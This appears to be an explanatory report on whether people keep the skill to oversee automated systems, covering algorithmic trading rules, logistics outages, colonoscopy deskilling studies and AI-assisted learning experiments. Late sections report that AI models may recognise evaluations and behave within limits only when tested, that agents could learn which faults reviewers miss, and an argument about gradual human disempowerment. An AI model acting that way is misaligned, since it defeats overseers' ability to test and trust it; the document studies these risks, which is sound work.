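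Compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the details and be able to reach whoever controls the kill switch at any time. The firm must also test periodically that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

RTS 6 requires a firm to test every year whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It sets no numerical standard for staff skills. Each firm decides which skills matter, how to evaluate them and how often, so one firm might make its staff diagnose a simulated fault while another gives them a short quiz.

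Firms also assess themselves through a yearly report, written by risk staff, on their algorithms, governance and continuity arrangements. Internal auditors check the report if the firm has any, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any problems. This should work well for finding missing controls, which an auditor can check against a list, but it is less reliable for finding missing knowledge, because people may not know what they don't understand, as happened at AccComp.

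### What British supervisors found in 2018 and 2025

The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) came out a month after RTS 6 took effect and described what the regulator had seen before then at trading firms, investment banks and investment managers. All the firms it reviewed had the main kinds of pre-trade control, though some of the controls were crude. Some firms set limits so far above their normal trading that they would have struggled to show that the limits had any effect.

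Oversight by compliance staff and senior managers was weaker. At most of the smaller firms that specialised in algorithmic trading, compliance staff took part throughout an algorithm's development but didn't necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms with more complex businesses, they were not always fully involved. Senior managers were often well informed, but some at firms that didn't specialise in algorithmic trading knew too little about it.

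The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms' self-assessments were better than those in 2018, and their governance had matured. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls and introduced new algorithms cautiously, with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

Compliance was still weak at some of these firms. The best compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and, before an algorithm went live, questioned developers about how it would behave. Others knew too little to challenge the trading effectively, and some staff had a weak understanding of the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some firms' self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff.

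The two reviews can't serve as a before-and-after test, because the first included banks and investment managers, and the FCA doesn't say how many firms in either review had weak compliance staff. All ten firms in the second review had adequate pre-trade controls, but this isn't clear evidence of progress because every firm in the earlier review had controls too.

The evidence of improvement is strongest for governance and paperwork, which the FCA could also see most easily. The FCA first read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, then requested data and met the firms. The published review doesn't describe any test in which staff had to find a fault. A firm could therefore have done well or badly because of its documents, regardless of how well its staff could diagnose problems.

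None of this shows that compliance staff lost a skill, since most of them probably never knew how to analyze a trading algorithm. RTS 6 required firms to build up some of that knowledge, but several years later some still hadn't built enough.

The review also found firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers without a good technical understanding of how they had been developed. Firms using such algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests. RTS 6 still holds the trading firm fully responsible and requires it to know enough about bought-in software to meet its obligations. If the supplier's tests miss a fault, a firm without that knowledge has little chance of finding it before the algorithm starts trading.

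The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. Two also had to provide attestations, which are formal statements meant to ensure they improved, according to the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA had sent firms no further data requests since the review, but only a few weeks had passed when it responded.

Rules can also strengthen compliance staff without teaching them to program. Germany requires firms to tag each order with the algorithm that produced it, and Nathan Coombs found in *What is an algorithm?* (2016) that this rule strengthened compliance officers, plausibly because an officer who sees a strange order can ask about a particular algorithm without having to read its code. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader are responsible for every order. Knowing this would help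 most at firms that divide up their code.

### New guidance and new failures in 2026

European supervisors checked firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, as a follow-up to a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. They found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that the way firms ran them was "not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding. Several of its recommendations would have helped in the incidents at Knight and Citigroup:

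- A firm should compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that a router can't go on sending them indefinitely.
- A soft block, which a trader may override, should require some effort to dismiss, such as typing the order details again.
- Repeated soft-block warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading.
- Traders should not be able to override a hard block by themselves, and risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to its limits.

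Retyping an order is a simple defence against automation bias. It makes the trader look at the numbers again and needs no extra skill. The recommendation on hard blocks does more to change who needs skill, because it moves the judgement from the trader to the people who set the limits. Approval by compliance staff adds little if they don't understand the controls.

It could also make limits so troublesome to change that firms set them very high to avoid having to change them often, a risk the FCA had warned about in 2018. A hard block set that high would satisfy an inspector who only asked whether traders could override it, but would let most mistakes through.

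ESMA wants a firm's contract with an outside supplier to let the firm suspend an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. The firm can then intervene even if it doesn't understand the fault, but it may still need the supplier to find out what went wrong and whether it is safe to start trading again.

In November 2026, more than eight years after RTS 6 took effect, the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, data management and operational resilience. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that the FCA had identified failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions. The annual reviews evidently hadn't caught every gap, though they may have caught many others that never became public. It is also unclear whether the staff lacked skill or the monitoring software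 never showed them the relevant trades.

### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries also have rules, called practice floors, that set the minimum amount of recent hands-on practice an operator must have. Gan and Gan describe two American examples.

A licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

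An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This much lighter requirement mainly exercises a pilot's handling of the aircraft, not the navigation that pilots in Casner and colleagues' study struggled with more. A pilot could meet it for years without navigating unaided.

Counting shifts has a similar limitation. A reactor operator can spend all 56 hours watching a plant that runs perfectly. The operator stays familiar with the control room and with normal readings, which matters for detecting faults, but gets no practice in dealing with them. The annual test and the rehearsed emergencies are much better evidence of skill. The shift count is useful mainly because it stops people from going straight from a desk job to the controls.

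In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal service and training, because continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce that skill. According to Gan and Gan, an audit three years later by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also not well positioned to determine how often pilots flew manually.

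Trading firms would have trouble copying a minimum-hours rule for manual work, because quoting stocks by hand would teach staff little about overseeing the software. A more useful rule would set a minimum number of faults to diagnose. For example, each person who monitors an algorithm might have to diagnose three simulated faults every quarter, including one they hadn't seen before.

Many trading firms already have most of what they would need to test how quickly staff notice a failure. RTS 6 requires them to test algorithms away from the live market, and the FCA found that some firms replay past periods of market stress and quickly add new ones. These tests examine how the algorithm behaves, but with some extra work, a firm could freeze a data feed in the same simulator and measure how long staff took to notice. Tyler Capital's simulated disaster came closer to this than anything in the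 rules, but it mostly tested the firm's safeguards.

### Drills in logistics

A warehouse could copy a practice floor more easily, because people can still pick orders from paper lists. But published accounts of the outages at Maersk, Morrisons, UNFI and Asahi don't mention any rehearsals of paper picking, although UNFI had continuity plans.

These accounts also don't mention a regulator that required a drill or inspected the results, whereas RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year. Some of the logistics firms may have held unreported drills, but any drills at UNFI apparently didn't solve a basic problem, since managers couldn't phone staff to tell them to stay at home. The emergency contact test in RTS 6 is meant to expose that sort of weakness, and it would take a warehouse a few minutes.

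A proper drill costs more, though perhaps less than managers fear. Suppose the grocery warehouse that ships 100,000 cases a day with its software and 40,000 on paper works 16 hours a day. In a two-hour drill it would ship 5,000 cases instead of 12,500. If it lost the other 7,500 for good, at a profit of 10p a case, the drill would cost £750, or £9,000 a year with monthly drills. Overtime or penalties for late deliveries could easily cost more than the lost profit, so it would make sense to start with one aisle on a quiet day.

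The details of the drill would determine which skills it maintained. If the most experienced planner ran it every time, the warehouse would depend on one person, as AccComp did on its "key user". A drill that staff knew about in advance, with a fresh stock list ready, would mostly test whether they could keep working. To test whether staff noticed errors, a manager could enter the wrong case size for a slow-selling product and measure how long it took someone to report it. The manager would have to choose a product that no customer urgently needed and correct the record afterwards.

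### Which measures test skill, and what they cost

The table compares the main measures. The costs are rough judgements, and the figures in hours assume a team of ten.

| Measure | What it establishes | Does it test unaided skill? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's certificate | Someone senior is accountable | No | Little beyond the yearly review |
| RTS 6 self-assessment | The firm has examined its systems and procedures | Only if the firm chooses to test its staff | Staff time, sometimes outside auditors |
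| Emergency contact test | The right people can reach each other | No, but it tests whether they could intervene | Minutes |
| Yearly continuity test | The fallback works | Partly, if staff actually use it | Lost output or weekend work |
| Reactor operators' shifts | Recent time at the controls | No | At least 2,240 hours a year, mostly useful work |
| Pilots' takeoffs and landings | Recent practice of a narrow task | No | Little for pilots who fly regularly |
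| Reactor operators' annual test | Ability to do the job on the day | Yes, for the events it covers | Examiners, simulator, staff time |
| Detection test with known errors | Share of errors that people catch unaided | Yes | About 100 hours a year |

The last row is Gan and Gan's test, with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones. At three minutes a case, it would take each person ten hours. One person's sensitivity score, d′, is too imprecise to show a small decline, but a team gives a much clearer answer. Each score has a standard error of about 0.25, so if the same ten people take comparable tests two years running, the standard error on their average change is

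0.25 × √2 / √10 ≈ 0.11

A fall of 0.5 in d′ would then be easy to detect, unless some people had declined far more than others. With false alarms at 5%, that fall would cut the share of errors people caught from 50% to 31%.

Testing therefore takes less than a twentieth of the hours that a reactor-style floor would, but it can only show that staff have a problem. Restoring the skill takes practice, and Gan and Gan warn that counting course hours or requiring human clicks doesn't establish that people have learned anything. They add that staff can practise without giving up the software. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. How well a simulator worked for a stock planner would depend on whether it included the unusual cases that come up in real work.

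A firm that can't provide the practice can still improve its fallback a little by telling staff to be more suspicious when the automatic checker fails. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation that relied on the best checker catches only 21.5% of errors at first, with 5% false alarms. If its staff accept 20% false alarms, they catch 50.6% with no extra skill. Out of 1,000 sound orders, they would then wrongly flag 200 instead of 50. A trading desk could hardly investigate that many in time, but a warehouse team checking the next day's orders might manage it.

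## Are people losing the skill to check work now done by AI?

Hospitals already collect figures similar to the detection tests that Gan and Gan propose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided detection rates before and after they get used to working with it.

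### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once the centres had AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

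Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study's main weakness is that its two groups of patients came at different times. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall. She also thinks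 the statistical adjustments probably did not account for all the differences between the two groups.

The results with AI switched on are also odd. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, down from about 28% without AI a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would suggest a rate of about 34%. That may be too optimistic, because hospitals often see less benefit than trials do, and Zhou's own hospital saw none. But even a device with no effect should have left the rate at about 28%. The shortfall isn't statistically significant, so it could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors searched less carefully even with AI or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find.

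*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with other measures in the study, which did not significantly decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. The first result is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because the average fell by about 20%, roughly the same proportion as the detection rate. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is better evidence, although these tend to be larger and so easier to see.

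Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years, and they were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they used AI.

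van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish team described its own work as "hypothesis-generating".

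A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor was inattentive or had lost the skill to spot it. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because a few days without AI might restore a doctor's attention but not a lost skill.

### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

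| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors averaged about 17 months between their first and last sets of examinations, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

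Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the idea that doctors had become inattentive rather than unskilled.

A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report on a centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so doctors worked both with and without it during the same period, as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring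 but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In those data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and found invasive cancers more than twice as often. If the letter is right, a steady detection rate could hide a decline in finding the growths that matter most. A trading firm could miss a similar decline if it scored its monitoring staff on how many faults they caught and counted a misspelt client name the same as a runaway order.

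One study showed a fall and two showed none, so the Polish figure is better treated as a warning than as a known effect of using AI.

### Learning a programming library with AI

The Polish doctors were experts long before AI arrived, but many of the people who check AI's work in the future will have learned their jobs when AI was already in use.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

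The programmers who'd had AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check AI-written code. The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors as they worked, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how the group without AI learned more, which is close to Bainbridge's view that people learn by acting and seeing the result.

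The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
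| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The highest scorers, only two people, let the AI write code, as one of the low-scoring groups did, but then asked questions about the code. That is too small a group to base a training policy on, and nobody told the programmers how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have learned more with any tool. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so extra effort doesn't seem to help unless it involves thinking about the code.

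The experiment measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. The participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. Newer coding agents do much more of the work than a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less with an agent, but they didn't test this.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. A firm that tests its staff's unaided skill may well have the same trouble, particularly if people think their jobs depend on the score.

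### Failing to learn and losing a skill

The programmers had no prior skill with Trio to lose, so Gan and Gan treat the experiment as evidence about how people form skills, not about how an existing ability to check work declines. Both problems occurred at the accounting firm AccComp, where Sue's knowledge faded and Amy never fully acquired hers.

Retesting experienced staff would show whether they had lost skill, but not whether newcomers were learning. The experts' scores could stay steady for ten years while nobody learned enough to replace them. To measure that learning, a firm has to compare newcomers with earlier recruits at the same stage of their careers.

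Some experiments measure a bit of both. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that would give them the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who'd had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who'd worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

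That experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test given beforehand. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

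Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Some of the AI group may also have stopped trying, because they were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong. A trader with money at stake might not give up so easily.

As in the programming experiment, results varied with how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Neither group had help, so those who chose not to use the AI were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of those who asked only for hints.

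### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, will make human checking worse. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people get tired and approve requests without much thought. People who oversee agents also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge's operators did.

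Bad checking could also affect the AI itself, because developers commonly use people's approval to train AI models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward agents for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make problems even harder for the next reviewer to spot. An agent might also learn which faults people tend not to look for.

The paper makes an argument and reports no new measurements. Automation bias is well established, but the evidence on coding agents is thinner. In some of that research, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. Interviews can reveal these habits but can't show how many errors get through. The claim that reviewing an agent's work is dull rests on people's own accounts.

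Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI had weaker brain connectivity. Margondai and colleagues treat it as "suggestive at most", because it had only 54 participants and a published comment has documented problems with its analysis. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Their central claim, that someone who oversees an agent for months gets worse at finding its errors, is largely an inference from research on other kinds of automation.

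One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves its user to judge the results, while an agent takes actions and requires its user to keep track of a whole plan. Margondai and colleagues give more weight to the record of older tools, citing reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a review covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

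These two results are a good reason not to assume that every tool weakens the people who use it. But neither involves work much like checking an agent. Schools also went on teaching arithmetic after pupils got calculators, and healthier people may simply use more technology. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might be different because it takes over composing ideas as well as storage and calculation, but they call this a hypothesis.

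Mitchell and colleagues suggest some remedies that would also test their claim, such as planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If a team caught 80% of planted errors in its first month and only 60% of equally difficult ones a year later, that would be direct evidence of a decline. As in Gan and Gan's test, the firm would also have to test the same people without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance.

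### Why code output doesn't measure unaided skill

Some figures from software firms seem to show that human checking is holding up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid didn't rise.

This is good evidence that people and AI together can produce more without an obvious drop in quality. But a firm reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem with it. If 40 out of 1,000 changes are faulty and staff catch half of them, the firm reverts 20, or 2%. Now suppose output doubles to 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, and staff catch only a quarter of the faulty ones. The firm reverts 40, which is still 2%. There is no sign that this happened at the firm, but a steady share of reverted changes can't rule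 it out. Better AI could also keep the share low while the reviewers' own skill declined.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. This suggests its programmers were still getting some practice. It doesn't show how much, because a person can steer an AI by rewriting its plan or by typing one sentence. It also doesn't show how well those programmers would do without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, everyone in the AI group took some part in the work, but average scores ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how they took part.

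*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why figures like these are easy to misread. Records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and are much weaker evidence of whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale on which firms now use AI. The paper concludes that neither kind of evidence can yet settle whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

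None of these researchers tested the unaided skill of staff at a trading or logistics firm that uses AI agents. The colonoscopy studies are probably the closest to the work of a monitoring desk, because the doctor watches a screen for abnormalities that the software may or may not mark. But the doctor also steers the camera, so is more involved than someone watching an order router.

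## How far do trading and logistics predict what AI will do to oversight?

Warehouses may soon provide some of the missing evidence. In a survey of nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehousing professionals, 57% of organisations expected AI to be making or carrying out over a quarter of their daily warehouse decisions by itself by 2028, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026). Mecalux and a logistics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced the survey. Mecalux sells warehouse equipment and software, so it gains when warehouses automate.

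The 57% is an expectation, and it includes decisions that AI merely carries out. Companies give AI agents narrower authority today. Agents move stock without human approval in 51% of the uses that respondents described and correct data in 42%, but they make commitments to customers in only 22% and financial decisions in 12%. Usually the AI works within set limits while staff watch and can step in. About three-quarters of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, so staff have had little time to lose their skills.

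Letting an agent correct data could weaken oversight more than it seems. In the earlier example of a supplier that changed its case size, the same jars kept going missing. An agent that wrote off the missing jars every night would keep the stock figures roughly right, but it would also remove the pattern that could have helped a person discover that the case size was wrong.

### What probably carries over

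AI agents will take away routine practice, as older software did, because firms buy them to save people that work. This can happen without redundancies. In the survey, 56% of organisations said AI had mainly moved employees to higher-value tasks, and only 11% reported a smaller headcount. AccComp kept its accountants, but they still forgot how to account for fixed assets. Some 73% of organisations were training their warehouse-floor staff in new skills, but learning to use an AI system doesn't maintain the skills needed to work without it.

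The loss of oversight skill will probably stay hidden while the AI works, as it did at AccComp for seven years. A more reliable system could hide the loss for longer, and more of the people who once knew the work will have retired by the time the system fails.

Knowledge is also likely to become concentrated at vendors, perhaps more than it did with warehouse software. Morrisons could set up its warehouse system on its own servers within days, but no grocery distributor could repair a leading AI model. A distributor could instead rewrite the model's instructions, go back to an older version or change supplier. Even the supplier's engineers might not be able to explain a particular decision. However, replacing one general-purpose model with another may be much easier than replacing a warehouse management system, which would make a single vendor's failure less serious.

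### Whether skill can move to engineers again

When software replaced traders, much of the judgement about prices and limits moved to programmers and risk staff. A similar shift may not work as well a second time, because AI now does a lot of the programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what happens when AI companies use AI to develop more AI, reports that half of the new code at Google was AI-generated by early 2026.

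Chan and colleagues define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. They define *oversight capacity* as the expertise, staff and tools available for oversight. This doesn't include the ability to carry on without the system. They add that a company can have plenty of capacity and not use it, because review costs money or people are careless.

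AI could widen the gap. Researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors in it. A company may also employ fewer researchers, while AI produces far more code and experiments for them to review. But AI could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, leaving detailed logs of what it did, and checking other AI systems continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to find out which effects are stronger. They don't measure the gap, so their paper isn't evidence that it is growing.

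They also mention a comforting precedent. Programmers once wrote instructions close to the machine's own language, but most now write in simpler languages that a program called a compiler translates. Few could check the translation, and this rarely matters because compilers seldom make mistakes. If AI agents became that dependable, losing the skill of writing code might be equally harmless. But a compiler translates exact instructions, whereas an agent often has to work out what a vague request means, so someone still has to judge whether it produced what the firm wanted.

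The remaining human skill may therefore be in specifying and checking work. Margondai and colleagues think experiments support such a shift, but say it is barely visible so far in data on jobs. This shift raises the problem of how people will learn to check work they have never done. Shen and Tamkin found that using AI hurt programmers' ability to find errors more than their other skills.

### Errors that take months to notice

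Knight's staff saw unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened. Many mistakes by an AI agent will produce no such visible sign. For example, a supplier's contract may lack a clause that matters only in a dispute, or a forecast may be slightly too low for one kind of shop.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and one in 1,000 is faulty. Staff check one decision in 50, chosen at random, and recognise half of the faults they see. On average, they will catch one fault every 50 days, during which the agent will make about 100 faulty decisions. Even skilled staff could find very few faults because they check so few decisions.

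Knight's case took 45 minutes, but a well-documented case from government shows that such harm can go on for years. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts that a parliamentary inquiry found about 26,000 families had been wrongly accused of fraud. The authority's own conduct was also to blame, and nobody has shown that its staff had lost a skill.

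Slow errors do at least give people time to investigate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people look for problems in data gathered over days or weeks. A firm can also run an experiment, as the car-parts retailer did with its buyers' overrides. That can reveal a small, frequent error that no individual would notice, but it won't help much with a rare and serious one, because the data may contain no example of it until after the damage is done.

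### When switching off is expensive

Tyler Capital could withdraw from the market within half an hour because its trading system did one job, and the firm lost little by stopping it. A food distributor that uses the same agent to order stock, assign staff and answer suppliers would lose all three functions if it stopped the agent. Its managers might hesitate to do so over a suspected fault in the ordering, even if they had the authority and a working stop button.

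In the Mecalux survey, 54% of respondents said that better integration with warehouse management and business software would do most to speed up AI adoption. Integration makes an AI agent more useful, but it could also make the agent harder to remove unless the firm designs it so that staff can stop each function separately.

Frimpong argues that organisations often expect their old abilities to return once they withdraw an AI system, but they may lack skilled people and have lost confidence in human judgement. This is plausible, but his paper is conceptual and bases this point partly on the AccComp research, so it isn't separate confirmation. He also says nobody has documented how Amazon's discontinued hiring tool affected its recruiters afterwards.

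A firm could back up its main AI system with a second one from another supplier, or with a simple program that repeats last week's orders, and so might not need people to take over when the main system goes wrong. For stock ordering, this could well be cheaper than keeping planners' skills up, and it might also work better. Someone would still have to notice the error and decide to switch.

### How far AI can check AI

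An AI checker can read every decision, which people can't. But its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. In Gan and Gan's calculations, evidence from people and software adds up because the two sources are independent. Two copies of the same model probably aren't independent, and both may misread an unusual invoice in the same way.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily solve this. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although most of the experiments in the largest review used simpler systems than today's. A person may defer to a mistaken AI or overrule a correct one. The Zalando managers made both mistakes, but their better overrides were still worth a lot of money.

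AI could also help people stay in practice. A warehouse could use it to invent a new stock fault every week for a planner to diagnose, which would be cheaper than paying a consultant to write the exercises. Whether people learned anything would depend on how they used the AI, as in the programming experiment.

Testing the AI itself is harder than testing a trading algorithm. European rules require firms to test algorithms away from the live market, which works because a conventional order router can't detect whether it is connected to a simulator or an exchange. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model might therefore stay within its limits in a simulator but break them in a real warehouse, so a firm would also have to check random samples of live work. Tests of staff avoid this problem if they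 use a fixed set of past cases, because the model isn't involved.

### Does competition push people out?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a much broader version of the competition argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. If AI replaces that work, people could lose influence over all three, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose business to firms that hand control to AI, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". The paper lists trading and logistics among the few areas where software already makes some economic decisions.

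Kulveit and colleagues add that firms can lose skill before any automation arrives, which they call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A distributor that expects AI to plan its warehouses in 2028 has little reason to hire trainee planners in 2026. If the AI is late or disappointing, the distributor will lack both working software and planners. At AccComp, by contrast, the software came first. A firm that measured only its current staff's skills would miss anticipatory disinvestment.

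The trading record supports part of this argument. Competition led trading firms to automate quoting and some to cut automatic checks, but Tyler Capital still kept strict oversight. Oversight seems to be most at risk where it slows down the work. An AI agent that must wait for approval at every step would be slower than a rival's unsupervised agent. If staff instead check a sample of its work afterwards, it need not be slower.

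The record also covers only part of the argument. It can show whether firms with more oversight lose customers, but it contains very little evidence about governments or culture, and the conclusion that people would lose control permanently depends on both.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people will interpret what is happening, organise and resist, and that the resulting conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect the change. He cites the historian Roland, who compared technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

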